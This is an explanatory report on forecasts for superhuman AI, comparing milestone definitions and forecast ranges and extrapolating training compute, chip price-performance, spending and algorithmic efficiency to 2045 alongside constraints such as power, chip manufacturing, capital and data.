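# Extrapolating AI compute and capability trends to 2045, and how the range of forecasts for superhuman AI has changed

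## What is being forecast and how to read a forecast range

AI forecasters estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability and how probable each date is. They extend measured trends in computing hardware, training methods and test results. They also model how AI speeds up its own development, and ask researchers or people with good prediction records for their estimates. These forecasts matter because they indicate how long governments and developers may have to make the technology safe.

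*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large standing panel had put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some of this 23-year gap is real disagreement, but some exists because the two groups were forecasting different kinds of AI under different assumptions, which the years alone don't show.

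Projections of this kind customarily end at 2045. The date comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence in that year.

### The milestones

The nearest of the usual milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an AC as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for programming even if that meant giving up all its human programmers. Because this test compares losing all the human programmers with losing all use of AI in programming, an AC could still be worse than people at some parts of the job.

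Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough at both that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The milestone covers only AI research, so a SAR might be poor at other work, such as law.

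Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a version of this definition that someone could in principle check. Under that version, a TED-AI placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all of them at once.

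AGI refers to about the same level of capability, but the term has no settled meaning and each forecasting group defines it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of the human. A system that a company used only internally would not meet this definition. The panelists also forecast when more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists, so the 2050 figure is a date for expert agreement, which may come later than AGI itself.

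Surveys of AI researchers use two broader milestones. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task, from office work to plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey in the longest-running series, which asked about HLMI in wording that later rounds kept. The second milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) records that respondents to the FAOL question were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

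In principle, FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the newest survey round, run in December 2024, researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The two questions ought to have nearly the same answer, and the surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which is more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. A statement of "what AI researchers expect" therefore omits the most important information if it doesn't name the question they were asked.

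Superintelligence is the hardest of the purely cognitive milestones. It means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap over the best humans twice as large as the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A forecaster could consistently date superintelligence before either HLMI or FAOL, because both also require physical work, such as fixing a roof, that a superintelligence without good robots couldn't do.

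Some forecasters predict when an event will happen rather than when AI will gain an ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that people use "timelines" to mean, among other things, the time until AI has some given impact in the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events may come well before or well after any particular AI system is built.

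### Compute and effective compute

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training compute measures the amount of work, not how fast it is done, so a chip that runs twice as fast halves the training time but uses the same number of FLOP.

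More compute generally makes for a better model, but so do better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new technique gets last year's results from a third of the arithmetic, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

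Suppose a company trains a model this year with 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Next year it uses four times as much compute, and its methods have become three times as efficient. The new model is then about as good as one trained with 12 × 10²⁶ FLOP using this year's methods, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from 80,000 Hours, gives these annual growth rates for recent years. Two years at that pace multiply effective compute by 144.

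Estimates of efficiency depend on which kind of performance the analyst holds fixed when calling one model "as good as" another, because a method may help a great deal with one kind and hardly at all with another. Earlier studies often used a model's success at predicting text. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this misses improvements made after the first stage of training, including the training that teaches models to reason through problems. For a survey of forecasters, it therefore defined effective compute using an imagined panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value. This definition captures more of what people care about but relies on judgment. Unlike training compute, which is a count, effective compute is an estimate, and two careful analysts can get different figures for the same model.

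### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Forecasters usually describe the pace by the doubling time, which follows from the yearly growth factor *g*:

doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log *g*

Fourfold yearly growth means a doubling every six months. Twelvefold growth means one about every three and a third months.

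On an ordinary graph, an exponential trend looks almost flat until the last few years, so a reader can't tell whether early growth was fast or slow. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If growth slows, the line bends down. It bends up if each doubling takes less time than the last, which is called superexponential growth.

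A straight trend line is easy to extend too far. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of task that AI models can complete in coding, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Over the 228 months from the end of 2026 to the end of 2045, a seven-month doubling time would multiply task length by about 6 billion, and a four-month doubling time would multiply it by about 140 million billion. The two trends look similar over a year or so, but by 2045 they differ by a factor of more than 20 million, and it is doubtful that either number describes anything real.

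As a rule of thumb, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, projecting a trend to 2045 requires it to have held for nearly two decades already. The rule is crude and doesn't account for causes, but it explains why forecasters treat projections to 2028 and 2045 as different kinds of claim, even when both come from the same graph.

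### Medians, ranges and tails

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and the headline date is one point in that spread. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 25% and 75% points are the years by which that chance is 25% and 75%, and the range runs from one to the other. For AGI, the expert panel's figures were 2039, 2050 and 2065, a range of 26 years. This forecast leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before 2039 or has not arrived by 2065, so neither its arrival in 2035 nor its absence in 2060 would be strong evidence against the forecast.

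Surveyors can estimate such a curve by naming a probability and asking for the year, or by naming a year and asking for the probability. AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher surveys, uses both methods. Respondents' answers to the two kinds of question often don't fit a single curve, which is a reason not to read much into a shift of a year or two.

Most of these curves have a long tail on the late side. In a December 2025 post, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. He has since moved his dates forward, but the shape is typical, with five years between the 10% point and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90% point. The event can't happen in the past, which limits the early side, but progress could always stall for decades. The long tail explains how Daniel Kokotajlo, in the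 same post, could give a median of 2030 for an Automated Coder and still leave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

The far end of a forecast's tail is also its least firm part. Lifland's model gave a 90% point of 2062, which he moved 23 years later on judgment, while his median moved by less than two years. Researcher surveys show a similar pattern, with forecasts for two milestones much closer together under fast progress than under slow progress. For the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037, but the 50% points are 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116.

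Many forecasts also carry a condition, and headlines tend to drop it. The panel's 2050 holds only if a majority of panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the plain probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. Reading between the published points, the year at which the plain probability reaches 50% is about 2057, and the chance by 2045 comes to a little under a third. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

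The AI Futures Project's 2027 date depends on a different condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The project urgently calls for such a slowdown in the same post. If companies or governments followed that advice and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met. An unconditional forecast would also have to include the probability of a slowdown.

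### Uncertainty and disagreement

The range within one forecast measures how unsure the forecaster is. Disagreement is the distance between the medians of different forecasters or groups, and it can be small even when each forecaster is very unsure. On the panel, experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The two groups nearly agree on the median, but both are unsure of the date. The experts' own range is almost nine times as wide as the three-year gap between the medians.

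Confident forecasters can also produce a broad average if they disagree with each other. If ten forecasters are each sure of the date to within two years, but their dates run from 2030 to 2060, averaging their curves gives one broad curve, much like that of a single person who has no idea. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters are unsure or are confident but disagree. New evidence should bring unsure forecasters closer together, but confident ones will first have to settle whose reasoning is wrong.

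Disagreements are easiest to interpret when forecasters name the same milestone and have seen the same evidence. Mowshowitz read the AI Futures Project's November update and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". The AI Futures Project thinks 2027 is likely. This modest difference is about how to weigh the evidence. The gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel is much larger, and it remains when similar milestones are compared. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their closest equivalent to the panel's AGI, would arrive before 2028. The median expert, answering in the spring, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

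## Growth in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, carried forward to 2045

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of estimates that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November. At the central rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months.

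Extending that line to 2045 gives a number too large to be believable. Some of the growth has come from better chips, which might plausibly keep improving for two decades. But much of it has come from companies spending far more money and training for longer, and neither spending nor run length can keep growing for that long at anything like recent rates.

### Where the growth comes from

The compute used in a training run equals the speed of each chip times the number of chips times how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for large models released since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the growth came from faster chips, two-fifths from more chips and a third from longer runs. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold annual growth. Training compute measured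 directly grew 4.2-fold a year, and the two figures differ because the data on each factor cover different models.

For a long projection it is more useful to count in money, since a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much leaves a company no better off:

training compute = money spent on the run × operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $2 million, while training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $500 million. Compute rose 1,600-fold between the two models because spending rose 250-fold and each dollar bought 6.5 times as many operations. Per year, compute grew 4.2-fold, spending 2.9-fold and operations per dollar 1.4-fold. This compares only two models, but the larger datasets also show that most of the growth came from higher spending.

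The spending figure already accounts for run length. It includes the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run uses, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much.

**Spending.** An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold, which fits better with recent compute growth. Combined with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chips' computing power per dollar, the faster rate implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, and the slower rate implies 3.6-fold. Anthropic's total spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, although these totals include the cost of serving users.

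**Chip price-performance.** Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year, after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

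A longer comparison gives about the same rate as the twelve quarters, which include only one big change of generation and would be a weak basis for a 19-year projection on their own. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, also a rise of 49% a year. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the rate at 35%. All these figures use the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets, and real workloads often run well below those speeds.

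**Run length.** Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This growth has a limit because chips and methods improve during a run, and beyond some length a developer would do better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

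Training runs may have already stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites accounts that leading runs have settled at around two months. If a two-month run instead kept growing 1.4-fold a year for 19 years, it would last about a century.

### The world's supply of chips

Training runs also draw on a limited stock of chips. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. This is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led to a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. They also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

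Growth estimates depend heavily on the years they cover. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. An analyst who extrapolated from that period would have started with a growth rate that was already out of date.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of new computing power only 2.5-fold, the largest runs must be using a growing share of the world's chips or running for longer. *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is operating. If run length stayed fixed, however, fivefold growth would double that share every year, and one run would need every AI chip in the world after a little over five years. Epoch AI argues that as leading companies take a larger share, their growth will become tied to growth in total chip production.

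### Nineteen years of growth

Fourfold growth a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, would multiply training compute by about 270 billion (4¹⁹) over the 19 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2045. Fivefold growth a year would multiply it by about 19 trillion.

The cost of a run rules both figures out. Suppose that a leading run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or 120,000 times as much. If spending grows by a factor *g* each year, the time until one training run costs as much as everything the world produces in a year is:

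years = log 120,000 ÷ log *g*

If the cost of the largest training run starts at $1 billion and grows 2.5-fold a year, it would equal world output in about 13 years. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, this would happen in 2040 (2.4-fold a year) or 2036 (3.5-fold). The $1 billion starting point is probably too low, since Grok 4 cost half that in mid-2025. Starting from $3 billion would bring the date forward by about a year. The faster trend looks doubtful long before 2036, because a single run would cost 1% of world output by 2032.

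Even the slower growth in chip production can't last until 2045 unless chips get cheaper much faster or AI makes the world economy grow much faster. If the total computing power of chips sold rises 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending must be rising about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year already. At 1.7-fold growth, it would equal world output in about nine years.

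Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, training compute grows at about the rate of chip price-performance, plus a few per cent. A more believable projection therefore has a fast phase followed by a slow one. *AI in 2030* argues that growth of four- to fivefold a year is feasible until 2030, which allows four years of fast growth. Growth over the remaining 15 years would then depend mainly on improvements in chip price-performance.

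| Assumed growth in training compute | Total multiple by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|
| 4-fold for 19 years | 270 billion |
| 5-fold for 19 years | 19 trillion |
| 4-fold for 4 years, then 1.4-fold for 15 | 40,000 |
| 5-fold for 4 years, then 1.49-fold for 15 | 250,000 |
| 3.6-fold for 4 years, then 1.49-fold for 15 | 65,000 |

The last row leaves out the growth in run length during the fast phase, which lowers the growth factor from 5 to about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

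The three two-phase projections differ from each other by a factor of about six, much less than they differ from the straight-line projections. The date of the slowdown affects them much more, because each extra year of fivefold rather than 1.49-fold growth multiplies the final figure by 3.4. If the fast phase lasted until the end of 2034, the projection of 250,000 would rise to more than 30 million.

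### A projection that expects a slowdown

Epoch AI based a 2022 projection on a dataset of more than a hundred notable models going back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards, when deep learning became the dominant approach. The earlier pace is close to Moore's law, the long-standing pattern of chips doubling in capacity about every two years. Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to something like that pace, because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy for long, but it treated the date of the slowdown as uncertain.

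It considered three scenarios for how fast computing would get cheaper. They allowed the six-month doubling to continue for another 8, 12 or 18 years, and Epoch AI gave them weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, which were its own best guesses. Each of 10,000 simulated futures then drew a date for the change and blended the two growth rates:

*g\** = *g*(fast)^*w* × *g*(slow)^(1 − *w*)

The weight *w* starts at 1 in 2022, so growth is fast at first. The weight then falls gradually, so no simulated future has a sudden break. An earlier reversion date makes it fall sooner. (Epoch AI describes *w* as one half on the reversion date, but its formula gives 0.61.)

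In the median projection, the largest run uses 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP in 2025, 10²⁸·⁷ in 2030, 10³²·⁴ in 2040 and 10³⁵·³ in 2050. Compute grows about 3.6-fold a year in the late 2020s, 2.4-fold in the 2030s and 1.9-fold in the 2040s. Interpolating between these points gives a roughly 10 million-fold increase over the 19 years to the end of 2045. That is far below the straight-line figures but about 40 times the 250,000 above, mainly because in the 2022 method growth stays well above the pace of chip improvement throughout the 2030s.

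The slowdown in these results is mostly an assumption. The two growth rates came from data, but the timing of the change between them came from the scenarios and their weights. Epoch AI acknowledged this and called its results projections rather than predictions. It wanted to see when compute might reach the amounts that the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2020 could be enough for transformative AI.

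So far, the projection has been too low. Its upper bound for 2025 was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used more than three times that. This suggests that the interval was too narrow even for a forecast three years ahead. It is only weak evidence about whether a slowdown will come, since most of the projected slowing was due after 2025.

### How errors compound

An error in the estimated yearly growth factor compounds every year. After 19 years, a 1% error in the factor makes the projected total wrong by 21%, and a 10% error makes it wrong by a factor of six. The measured growth rates are uncertain by much more than 10%.

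| Quantity | Yearly growth | Interval | 19-year total, low end | 19-year total, high end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 340 | 15,000 | 44 |
| Training compute | 5 | 4–6 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2,200 |
| Cost of a leading run | 2.4 | 2.0–3.1 | 520,000 | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 4,100 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 2–6 | 520,000 | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 billion |

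The intervals are 90%, except the one for cost, which is 95%. The efficiency figure is the one Epoch AI used to work out the longest sensible training run. Price-performance is the best measured of the four, but the high end of its 2045 range is still 44 times the low end.

These errors hardly matter over a few years. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI checked what an analyst could have projected in mid-2020, using only models from before GPT-3. The analyst would have estimated that compute was growing about threefold to sevenfold a year, depending on which models they chose. After three and a half years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of about 20, and the actual compute of Google's Gemini Ultra fell between them. After 19 years, the projections differ by a factor of 10 million.

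The intervals also leave out the possibility that the trend itself will change, because they show only how well a steady trend fits past data. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth in chip sales was such a change, and no interval around the 2023 rate would have included it unless the analyst had allowed for a change in trend. A projection to 2045 needs a separate judgment about how likely such changes are, and that judgment usually affects the result more than the measured rate does.

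### How analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than hardware because nobody can observe it directly. Analysts usually collect many models from different years, work out how much of their improvement extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. The simplest version is:

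*C* = *A* × *T*

Here *C* is an index of capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is efficiency. *A* also includes the effects of anything else that improved the models and any errors in measuring *C* and *T*.

The standard estimate of this kind comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They found that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

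Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the techniques behind that gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network that nearly all current language models use, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components saved less than half the compute. The changes they tested and the switch from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, to transformers together gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous estimates from other studies for techniques they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

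Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to 2023 training budgets, the trend implies an advantage of about 350-fold.

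They found a smaller effect of the same kind when developers changed how they divide compute between larger models and more training data. They calculated that this added another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Their reconstructed total was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

These larger figures depend on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change them considerably. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The finding that the gain increases with scale is better supported than the 350-fold figure, because the increase already appears among the model sizes tested.

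The estimates also differ because analysts don't measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves out better training data, which is hard to compare across models. Neither their estimate nor the 2024 one includes reasoning training, which another analysis cited by Gundlach and colleagues estimated to be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The statistical method may also be biased because more efficient models have tended to be larger. Correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, according to a 2025 critique that the paper cites.

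The choice of baseline can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. All the models in the series use the same methods, so the apparent progress comes entirely from using more compute.

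### Why efficiency can't be multiplied in at a constant rate

The obvious way to project effective compute to 2045 is to multiply the two trends. If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and reach about 2 × 10²² times its 2026 level. If the impossible hardware figure is replaced with the two-phase estimate of 250,000-fold growth by 2045, and efficiency still grows threefold a year, effective compute would reach about 3 × 10¹⁴ times its 2026 level.

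This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same pace after compute growth slows. If many of the measured gains appear only because models got bigger, they will slow too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model in which, once algorithms outpace training compute, improving them further does not raise capability until compute catches up.

Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain over LSTMs at 63% a year, during a period when compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the gain depends only on scale, each tenfold increase in compute raises measured efficiency about 2.2-fold. By this rough estimate, efficiency would grow about 15% a year if compute grew only 1.49-fold a year.

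If algorithmic efficiency triples every year until the end of 2030 and then grows 15% a year, it will multiply by about 640 by the end of 2045, compared with 1.2 billion at a constant threefold rate. Combined with 250,000 times as much training compute, that makes effective compute about 160 million times its 2026 level. The constant-rate projection is nearly 2 million times higher for the same hardware.

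The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that nobody invents anything as important as the transformer between 2030 and 2045. New methods could also come from areas that these measurements don't cover, as reasoning training did. But such inventions are rare and irregular, so a yearly average from one decade is a poor guide to how many will appear in the next two. A slowdown in compute could make them even rarer, because researchers need compute to run experiments, and some of the best ideas may show little benefit until someone tries them at large scale.

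## What could slow the growth of computing power before 2045

How much computing power AI has by 2045 depends mostly on when the current fast growth ends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found no clearly decisive obstacle that would end it before 2030. Work from 2026 gives more cause for concern about the years just after 2030, and several limits now seem likely to constrain growth between 2028 and the early 2030s. Chip manufacturing looks like the hardest limit to overcome.

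### Electric power and construction

The power used by the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year. It passed 100 megawatts by 2025, and *AI in 2030* projected about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants produce. Developers can spread a run over several data centers, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, so no single site has to supply all of this power.

The total supply of electricity is a bigger problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that if AI chip sales stay at their current level, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it, or build their own gas plants and solar farms, but they couldn't easily get it sooner by spending more.

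In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long companies must wait for new computing power at each scale of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
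| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time the next step takes. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for these delays moves that date to about 2035. Each 2.2-fold step takes about a third of a year longer than the last, so five steps take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years instead of one year each.

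So far there is little sign of this slowdown. OpenAI's spending on compute has since grown threefold a year, faster than the trend Epoch AI started from. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Epoch AI does expect growth in the size of the largest data centers to pause, with none much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then return to trend.

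### Chip manufacturing

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently its most advanced factories mostly made phone chips, so AI chip production could grow much faster than factory capacity by taking a larger share of it. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of that capacity. One more doubling would use the rest, and production could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds and equips new factories.

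Making more chips requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, the computing power added each year would grow a little over 1.5-fold annually, compared with 2.5-fold recently. Dean (2025) reached a similar result from different constraints in *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to the AI 2027 scenario. He expected chip packaging and memory to limit production growth to 65% a year through 2027, and the supply of silicon wafers to limit it to about 25% after that.

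Prices suggest that supply is already short. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, even though computing normally gets cheaper every year.

The leading companies also cannot keep outgrowing the industry for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need all of it by around 2029. They would hit the factory limit at about the same time as everyone else.

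### Capital

Some people in the industry think money will run out before chips do. An article in The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey, which projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total cost would approach $7 trillion. OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise about that much in early 2024, and his plan met with widespread disbelief.

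Lenders have been more willing than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, promised to absorb part of any losses on most of this debt. But investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. That seems right for tens of billions of dollars, but one company's borrowing during a boom is much weaker evidence that lenders would supply trillions.

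Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer grow faster than the industry as a whole, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 7% of world output.

### Training data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimated that the world's stock of public human-written text is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens and that developers could exhaust it before 2027.

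Newer model designs may need even more data. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it junk. Developers can train a model on the same text about five times without losing much. If the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, as it does when model size and data grow in proportion, five passes through the whole archive would be enough for a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Under *AI in 2030*'s projection, leading runs would pass that size shortly before 2030.

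Adding images, audio and video to text might increase the stock of training data tenfold, and models can generate more data by attempting problems and keeping the correct solutions. Epoch AI notes that, for its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. 80,000 Hours reports that this kind of training now uses most training compute. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop compute from growing, but it could make the extra compute much less useful for tasks such as running a business.

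### Moving data between chips

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, thousands of chips process a batch of data at the same time, exchange their results and update the model before the next step begins. Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic, but signals still take time to travel between them, so beyond some point the chips spend most of each step waiting for data.

Erdil (2024), writing for Epoch AI, found that moving data between and within chips becomes a serious bottleneck for training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which he thought runs might reach in about three years. He put a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Much larger batches might get around both limits because the chips would exchange results less often, but a model learns less and less from each extra example in a batch.

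When training runs would reach the latency wall depends on the other constraints. *AI in 2030* projects a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, runs would reach the wall, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, around 2033. If growth fell to 49% a year, the recent rate of improvement in chip price-performance, they would reach it around 2043. If factories and budgets slow growth first, the latency wall hardly matters before 2045.

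### The physical limits of chips

After the fast phase ends, most of the remaining growth has to come from better chips, and physics limits how good they can get. Chips have improved largely because engineers made transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, smaller and more energy-efficient. The thinnest parts of current transistors are a few nanometers across, or a few dozen silicon atoms at most. If engineers make the barrier inside a switch much thinner, electrons leak through it even when the switch is off.

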